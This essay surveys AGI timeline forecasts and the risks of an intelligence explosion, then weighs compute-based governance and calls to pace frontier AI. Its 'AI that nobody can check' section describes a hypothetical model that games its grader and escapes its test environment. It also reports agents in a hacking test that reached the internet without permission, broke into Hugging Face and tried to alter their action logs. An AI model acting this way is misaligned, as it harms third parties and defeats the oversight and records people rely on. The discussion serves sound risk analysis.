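| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. All the dates are conditional on science continuing without serious disruption, so they don't account for a war or a long ban.

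The same survey gives a 50% date of 2098 for when machines could take over every occupation, 56 years later than its date for every task. The two dates are hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that did every task better and more cheaply could do every job. The gap has shrunk from 105 years in 2022 and 69 in 2023, but Portfolio reports that the researchers cannot fully explain it.

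The way a question is framed also affects the answers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two versions, one asking for the year in which the probability reaches a given level and the other for the probability by a given year. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers to both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that framing such questions differently produces substantially different results. Many researchers probably have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked.

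AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got answers from only about 10% of them. Its *FAQ* argues that people underestimate how robust the survey is, partly because the 2022 write-up was terse. In 2023, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. A clearer problem is that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts finds names.

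Including more of them might well bring the dates forward. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees agreed that AI could come to improve itself recursively, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company staff know more about unreleased models but have more incentive to believe in them, so it is unclear which group to trust.

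A newer but much smaller poll shows how far opinion may have moved. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in October 2026. In this poll, AGI meant a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five. Yet 52% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must think that this breakthrough has already happened or will happen within five years.

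### A median with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts the same questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. The experts include computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's April and May 2026 round. Its demanding test for AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

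The panel's median chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 was 80%. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, but both apply only if AGI does arrive before 2100. Among the futures in which it arrives in time, half have it by 2050. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore:

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

An unconditional median is the year in which the overall chance reaches 50%, which happens when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts put the conditional chance at 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

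| Year | Chance of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, so leaving out the condition makes the experts' forecast seem seven years earlier than it is. This figure is approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. The gap grows quickly as experts become less sure that AGI will arrive. If they had given AGI only a 50% chance of arriving this century, the conditional median could still be 2050, but the unconditional median would be 2100.

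A median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. In 2025 the panel's median forecast gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

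*Introducing LEAP* originally misreported the panel's answer to one question, stating that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute corrected the summary after a reader pointed out that the experts had been asked what share of the panel would eventually say that the rapid scenario fitted best. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

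### Five questions side by side

Metaculus lets anyone submit forecasts and combines them. It has two long-running questions on AGI, and the latest values cited here are from 26 July 2026.

| Question | Who answers | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | about 1,800 forecasters | One system passes a written Turing test (being mistaken for a person), resolves ambiguous pronouns, beats three quarters of students at school mathematics and plays an old video game | August 2028 |
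| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | about 1,900 forecasters | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, assembles a model car and does well on exam questions and programming problems | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | 1,580 researchers | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | experts; superforecasters | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050; 2047 (if before 2100) |
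| AI Impacts, all occupations | researchers in the same survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

The forecast dates span 70 years, and 56 of those years separate the answers to two questions put to the same community of researchers. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, mainly because one question requires a stricter Turing test and a robot that can follow assembly instructions. Neither question requires AI to be able to run a company or choose a good research project. The 2028 date also depends partly on when someone runs the tests.

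But definitions do not fully explain the difference in dates. The institute's test leaves out physical work and has no price requirement, which should make it easier to pass than the AI Impacts test for high-level machine intelligence. Yet the institute's experts gave a later date, even though they answered 16 months after the AI Impacts respondents and had seen far better models. The most likely reasons are that different people answered and that the explicit professional standard in the institute's question made its experts think about the hardest occupations.

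The Metaculus dates have at times moved later as well as closer. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours recorded a median of 2031 for the harder question at the end of 2024. By July 2026 the median had moved more than a year later, despite AI's progress in between.

In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. A group's interests can affect its forecasts as much as its expertise does. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work in this field, where they then spend their days with colleagues who agree.

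### Forecasts of acceleration

The date AGI arrives gives little information about superintelligence, because AGI could improve quickly or slowly whenever it arrives. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress might speed up. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

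If effective compute now grows tenfold a year, tripling the pace would fit three years of growth into one, a thousandfold increase. This is milder than an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, but a one-in-five chance of it within four years is still high for something that would disrupt most long-term plans.

The pilot had so few participants that one or two different recruits could have noticeably changed either median. The forecasts were also made before METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, which found a roughly twofold speed-up. A new round of the pilot would probably produce higher numbers after that finding, although the assessment covers only one company and does not measure effective compute.

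### The record so far

Forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to pass particular tests later than it did. Hadshar describes a four-month tournament, held by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made and debated predictions, with incentives to be accurate and persuasive. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The institute later reported that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

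That surprise fits a pattern of forecasts that seem too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Cotra's forecast for METR's time horizon in 2026 also looked too low within two months.

Forecasts of AGI itself have more often been too early, and two from 1965 were wrong by decades. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

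Recent forecasters have revised their dates before those dates arrived. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) concerns an earlier milestone, AI that outdoes the best human programmers. Eli Lifland's median from one of its models was 2027 in April 2025, and an updated version gave 2029 a month later. By December, the AI Futures Project's median for full automation of coding was three to five years later than in its April model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes this change mostly to better modelling of how AI would speed up research, and less to new evidence about AI. In 2026 the group moved its dates earlier.

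The group's forecast date shifted by several years because the group improved its equations, so the date was never accurate to within a few years. The group never claimed that level of accuracy. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2039 when his median was 2027, and from 2026 to 2052 when it was 2029.

Forecasters can underestimate how soon AI will pass a test and still expect too much to follow from it. Chess once seemed to require general intelligence, but a machine beat the world champion in 1997 without having it. An expert who expected AI to take longer to succeed at the Mathematical Olympiad may therefore be wrong about AGI in either direction. Still, forecasters have so consistently predicted progress too late that there is good reason to distrust anyone who is sure AGI is decades away.

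### Ord's account of how timelines go wrong

In an interview recorded in July 2026, Toby Ord listed 14 mistakes people make about AGI timelines. The most relevant to the build-out is assuming that inputs will keep growing at the same rate. Compute has grown quickly partly because companies raised their spending and switched existing chip production to AI. A chip factory can make that switch only once, and new factories take years to build. Training data has a similar limit, since a year's new books and scientific papers add little to what people have already written.

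Any forecast that extends METR's line with a fixed doubling time makes this assumption, including the one-month and one-year projections in the previous section. An older model from Epoch AI also made it. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the model's default settings, which extended historical trends, gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI, though Epoch AI's staff did not present that as their overall view. Whitfill and colleagues avoid the mistake by letting compute growth slow and calculating the delay. Aschenbrenner partly avoids it, because his cluster table continues the trend to 2030 but he expected a "slow slog" afterwards.

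The Forecasting Research Institute's experts may err in the opposite direction. They expect the capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that cloud companies run, to grow by only 17% a year, from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 at the end of 2030. That total is less than the capacity of a single cluster in Aschenbrenner's table, and less than JP Morgan expects developers to add between 2026 and 2030. Compute would grow faster than 17% a year because newer chips do more computation per watt, but the panel's late AGI dates may still partly reflect its caution about the build-out.

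Ord also warns against treating the current benchmark as the last one. AI has gone from failing a test to mastering it many times, and nobody knows how many layers of ability remain. This objection applies to the Metaculus questions because they fix a list of tests in advance. A system that passed all of them would count as AGI even if it still could not hold down a job.

Another mistake on his list is treating AI research as only programming, or only the gradual improvement of existing designs. A forecast that superintelligence will follow automated coding within a year or two depends on the rest of AI research being automated quickly too. The AI Futures Project does model research taste separately. Skills are also slow to practise when the results can't be checked automatically. In Ord's example, an AI learning to run a café at a profit by trial and error would have to run 100,000 unprofitable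 ones first.

He separates intelligence from the ability to do a particular job. A new superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant graduate who is better than any other applicant for a first job but lacks the experience to run Apple. Gaining the necessary experience could take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. On this view, AI could be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense for years before it passed the Forecasting Research Institute's test, which requires it to beat leading professionals in every office occupation. The time needed to learn such jobs could explain part of the gap between 2050 and the dates AI companies give.

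Readers can also easily mistake forecasts of what could happen for forecasts of what will happen. AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do the work, whether or not anyone uses them for it, and the AI Futures Project's dates do not account for any deliberate slowdown.

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. He means AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has at least doubled the pace of science. His 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred, and he says he cannot rule out nine months. He argues that a government can still plan with a range this wide, and compares it to a town whose geologists disagree about whether a volcano will erupt within a year or in ten. He says the town needs an evacuation plan now and should also start on the earthworks.

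### How a short-timeline forecaster would answer

A forecaster can expect AGI within a few years and still accept that growth in inputs will slow. Much of the computing capacity due in 2027 and 2028 is already under construction, so if the crucial steps come before about 2029, the slowdown will come too late to matter. And if AI takes over part of the research, growth in AI labour can make up for slower growth in chips. Both replies could be right, but each depends on automated research arriving on time. If it arrived a few years late, Ord's objection would apply again.

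Forecasters can answer the objection that METR's trend has no defined endpoint by not relying on it alone. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) now also uses revenue and uplift, the extent to which AI makes researchers more productive. The change made its forecasts slightly earlier, and it reports somewhat more confidence in them. Uplift is more relevant to the argument than any benchmark, because it concerns AI research itself. Revenue is a weaker guide, since it also rises when customers find new uses for models that have not improved.

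The same forecaster can respond to expert opinion by pointing to the experts' record. They expected AI to succeed at the Mathematical Olympiad later than it did, and AI Impacts' respondents moved their date 17 years earlier between 2022 and 2024. If their date keeps getting earlier, it makes sense to anticipate the next revision. The AI Futures Project argues that people who study trends and build models will be "less unprepared for what happens", even if the models are imperfect.

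This is a fair argument against deferring to a survey median, but a weaker one for any particular early date. Metaculus's forecast for AGI moved later during a period of rapid progress, and the AI Futures Project's did the same in 2025. The panel's experts give a 20% chance of AGI, on a very strict definition, by 2039, which is far too high for a government to ignore. But they give an 80% chance that it comes after 2039 or never, and by that year companies will have replaced today's chips at least once.

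## What dangers would follow, and can data centres be used to limit them?

If the argument from data centres to superintelligence is right, most of the danger comes from speed. AI can only partly shorten the time that legislatures, safety testers and vaccine factories need. In the growth model that Chan and colleagues use, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. At that rate, twenty years' worth of progress at today's pace would happen while a law took two years to pass, and two and a half years' worth would happen during a 90-day safety review.

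Faster progress would also bring medical cures and other benefits years or decades sooner, so slowing down has a downside. But Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could do great harm.

### Threats that outrun defences

Suppose a company's automated researchers produce a model with expert knowledge of biology before the company has finished its safeguards against misuse. Someone uses the model to design a dangerous virus. Another AI system designs a vaccine within days, but people still have to manufacture it, ship it and inject it into one person at a time, while the virus spreads by itself. If infections doubled every week, they would grow about 16,000-fold during a 14-week delay.

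In cybersecurity, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, though organisations would still have to install the fixes. Chan and colleagues also note that AI may become superhuman in narrow fields long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval all take time.

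Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns the point about experiments into a simple model. An agent chooses hypotheses to test, and a share r of them would lead to progress. With probability β, which stands for its intelligence, it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of a useful test is:

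β + (1 − β) × r

If a tenth of the hypotheses are useful, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time. The cleverer agent progresses 4.8 times as fast, and could never progress more than nine times as fast, however rare useful hypotheses were. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, like physical experiments, and 9.4 when they were fast, like software tests.

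The result depends on the assumption that intelligence cannot make a test shorter or unnecessary. It is a good reason to doubt that new weapons or factories would appear within days of superintelligence, but it is much less reassuring about AI research and hacking, where most tests run on a computer.

### AI that nobody can check

The second danger is that an AI company loses control of its own systems. In one scenario, its staff let AI write the training code, choose the data and review the changes, because human review has become the slowest step. After a year, few of them can still find a subtle fault. One generation of the system learns to get high scores by deceiving the software that grades it, and passes this flaw on when it trains the next. A more capable successor then escapes from its test environment and runs copies of itself on computers the company does not control. Chan and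 colleagues think such a loss of control could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction.

AI might also speed up safety research and help people supervise other AI systems. Chan and colleagues count this as a reason for doubt, but they consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and report that recent models have become harder to oversee.

Something like the last step happened on a small scale in July 2026. OpenAI was running about 1,200 AI agents on tests of hacking ability, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. They communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

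The incident shows that AI agents can work together to break limits their developer has set, even when nobody has asked them to. It also shows that agents can attack isolation and record-keeping, two of the most basic safeguards, at the same time. It does not show that the agents were superintelligent, could have survived a determined shutdown or could build better successors. They were taking a hacking test, so attacking computers was close to their assigned task.

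In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) draws a more alarming conclusion. He accepts that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but fears that an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The incident is evidence for the misalignment in this forecast but not for the timing, which depends on how fast AI improves.

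### Power without checks

Courts, rival companies and foreign armies can restrain a government or a company only while it cannot vastly outthink them. Suppose one state automates AI research a few months before its rivals and uses the results to find weaknesses in their computer networks, turning a modest lead into a decisive one. A rival that sees this coming has a reason to strike first, so the prospect of an intelligence explosion could cause a war even if the explosion never happened.

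A similar danger exists within a country. Leaders who want to seize power normally need soldiers and officials to obey them, and some refuse. If AI did much of the state's work, far fewer people would have to cooperate. A company with secret access to a very persuasive model could also use it to influence key decision-makers.

Chan and colleagues' main reason for doubt is that technology spreads. They cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best private ones by only four months. But if the leader advanced ten times faster than today, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the current pace. The spread of technology is therefore reassuring only if the followers also speed up or the leader does not speed up much.

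### Why data centres are a possible point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can detect and measure compute, and deny people access to it, far more easily than they can control data or algorithms. An algorithm fits on a memory stick, but a gigawatt data centre needs hundreds of thousands of chips, a large building and as much electricity as a city. A few companies design the chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones. Epoch AI can track the largest sites using satellite images and permits, and a utility knows how much power each one draws.

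These advantages have limits. Epoch AI's database covered less than half of the world's AI compute in September 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. In November, members of Congress were negotiating bills that would require closer tracking of chips sold abroad.

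Chan and colleagues want governments to start by gathering information. Existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI that companies use internally for research or do not specify what to report. New rules could require companies to disclose how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their algorithms improve, who decides to give AI wider access and what goes wrong. Independent evaluators could test a system before its developer uses it internally, or work inside the company, as bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors do.

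They also propose closer oversight of data centres that run automated research. Operators, AI companies and governments would agree in advance how to pause particular research jobs in an emergency without switching off every customer's service. The riskiest tests would run on networks with no outside connection. Governments could also limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period.

An international agreement would need ways to catch cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and protection for whistleblowers. Much of this technology still has to be built and tested, so states could not rely on it if an intelligence explosion began soon.

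### What a power meter would miss

A software-driven intelligence explosion needs no new data centres, so refusing permits for new ones might come too late to stop it. Oversight would have to cover how existing sites are used. By the earlier estimate, 1% of OpenAI's inference compute could run 200,000 automated researchers if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's AI. A power meter would not reveal such a small change, and chip activity looks the same whether the chips are used to answer customers or to design the next model. Inspectors would need access to the company's records or to monitors on the chips.

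Better algorithms also weaken rules that apply above a fixed amount of training compute. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that both the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, and a failed Utah bill use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. About 38,000 leading chips would reach that threshold in three months at a third of their top speed. The table shows how the number of chips that could train an equally capable model in three months falls as algorithms improve.

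| Years from now | If efficiency triples each year | If efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38,000 chips | 38,000 chips |
| 1 | 13,000 | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,300 | 380 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 38 |

In the last case the training run would fit in roughly one rack. The table probably exaggerates the problem, because some improvements help much less in small training runs. The most advanced models will also still need large sites. Control over data centres could therefore slow the leading developers for some time, but could not prevent others from later reaching today's leading level.

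A government could lower the threshold every year, but the threshold would then cover more and more small developers. Chan and colleagues suggest focusing on companies whose AI is at the frontier of research ability or exceeds some set level. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from November 2026, OpenAI instead proposes using perplexity, which expresses a model's error in predicting text as a number of equally likely choices. An average error of 2.0 gives a perplexity of e², or about 7.4.

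Perplexity measures the result of training, so it stays valid as algorithms become more efficient. But it measures how well a model predicts text, while much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in their ability to do research. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, and wants the first threshold to depend mainly on how well people can monitor the model.

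### The turn to pacing

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but they did not call for a pause.

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access, having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and then trying to coordinate globally. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower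 pace within nine hours.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of the doubling time.

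In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay, Amodei still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He instead asked Congress for risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that builds AI. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to train future ones. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work.

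A waiting period sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. If training takes three months and the wait another three, a developer can complete only two rounds a year, so rounds cannot keep getting shorter indefinitely. But each round could still bring a large gain, since older models would keep doing research during the wait. The law would also have to define "new model" carefully, or a developer could avoid the wait by improving an existing model in many small steps.

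### Washington's refusal and the Chinese lead

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's first essay. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that he thinks whoever wins with AI wins. According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, his administration sees AI mainly as a contest with China, and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

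Later that month Trump signed an accord with the heads of the leading companies on internal and external audits. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary. The White House had also opposed the Utah bill. In 2026 Trump signed a federal law that speeds up permits for energy projects, partly to enable more data centres, as AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports.

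The November elections gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. They hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, short of the two-thirds majorities they would need to override a veto. Any speed limit before 2029 will therefore probably need either Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

One fear about limiting data centres is that the US would lose to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, halving training compute lowers a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 4.5 points, or slightly under four months of progress. One such cut would erase more than half of the American lead, though slower American progress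 would also give Chinese developers less to copy.

ChinaTalk thinks that delaying public releases would preserve more of the lead over Chinese developers, who would have to wait longer for new models to learn from. But a delay would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally for research. An agreement with China would avoid this trade-off. The two governments already have a hotline for AI incidents, but China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic", as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports.

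### Critics of the risk argument and of the remedies

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the premise behind all three dangers. He argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion assume extraordinary growth without enough evidence that it can last. Ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run out. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

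Thorstad's critique is most persuasive against the claim that AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people, because estimates of the returns to research effort are too uncertain to support that claim. But the dangers Chan and colleagues describe don't require such a large increase in intelligence. A burst that fitted ten years of progress into one and then ended could still overwhelm governments, even if Thorstad were right about everything that came afterwards.

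El Louadi argues that talk of extinction distracts people from unemployment, surveillance and the concentration of computing power, and lets the largest companies present themselves as the only ones able to keep AI safe. He draws on Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and the social theorist Shoshana Zuboff. He wrote in 2025 that standard methods were steadily reducing alignment failures, which is harder to believe after the Hugging Face incident. But his concern about a few companies controlling most of the compute overlaps with Chan and colleagues' third danger, and mandatory reporting would help with both.

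Warnings can also serve as advertising, because a company that says it fears its own product implies that the product is powerful. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after going public, and its shares rose by more than 10% that day, though they were also recovering from an earlier fall. The danger may be real whatever the companies' motives, and the delay put Anthropic at a disadvantage because competitors kept working. Outsiders should give more weight to evidence they can check, such as the records of the July attack, than to an executive's stated fears.

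Controls could themselves concentrate power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei would give officials an off switch without explaining who would restrain them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also expects the established companies to write rules that only they can afford to follow. Thresholds exempt small developers, but a start-up would face the full rules as soon as it became a serious competitor. Chan and colleagues share part of this concern and warn that a government could use badly designed controls to slow every company except a favoured one.

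Other critics think the proposed controls are too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that audits will achieve much unless someone has the power to act on them. He also reports that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised. Giving regulators the power to act on audits would answer his objection but strengthen Le Pogam's. Courts and published reasons for each halt could limit abuse of that power, but a court case can take months, and an intelligence explosion could bring years' worth of progress in that time.
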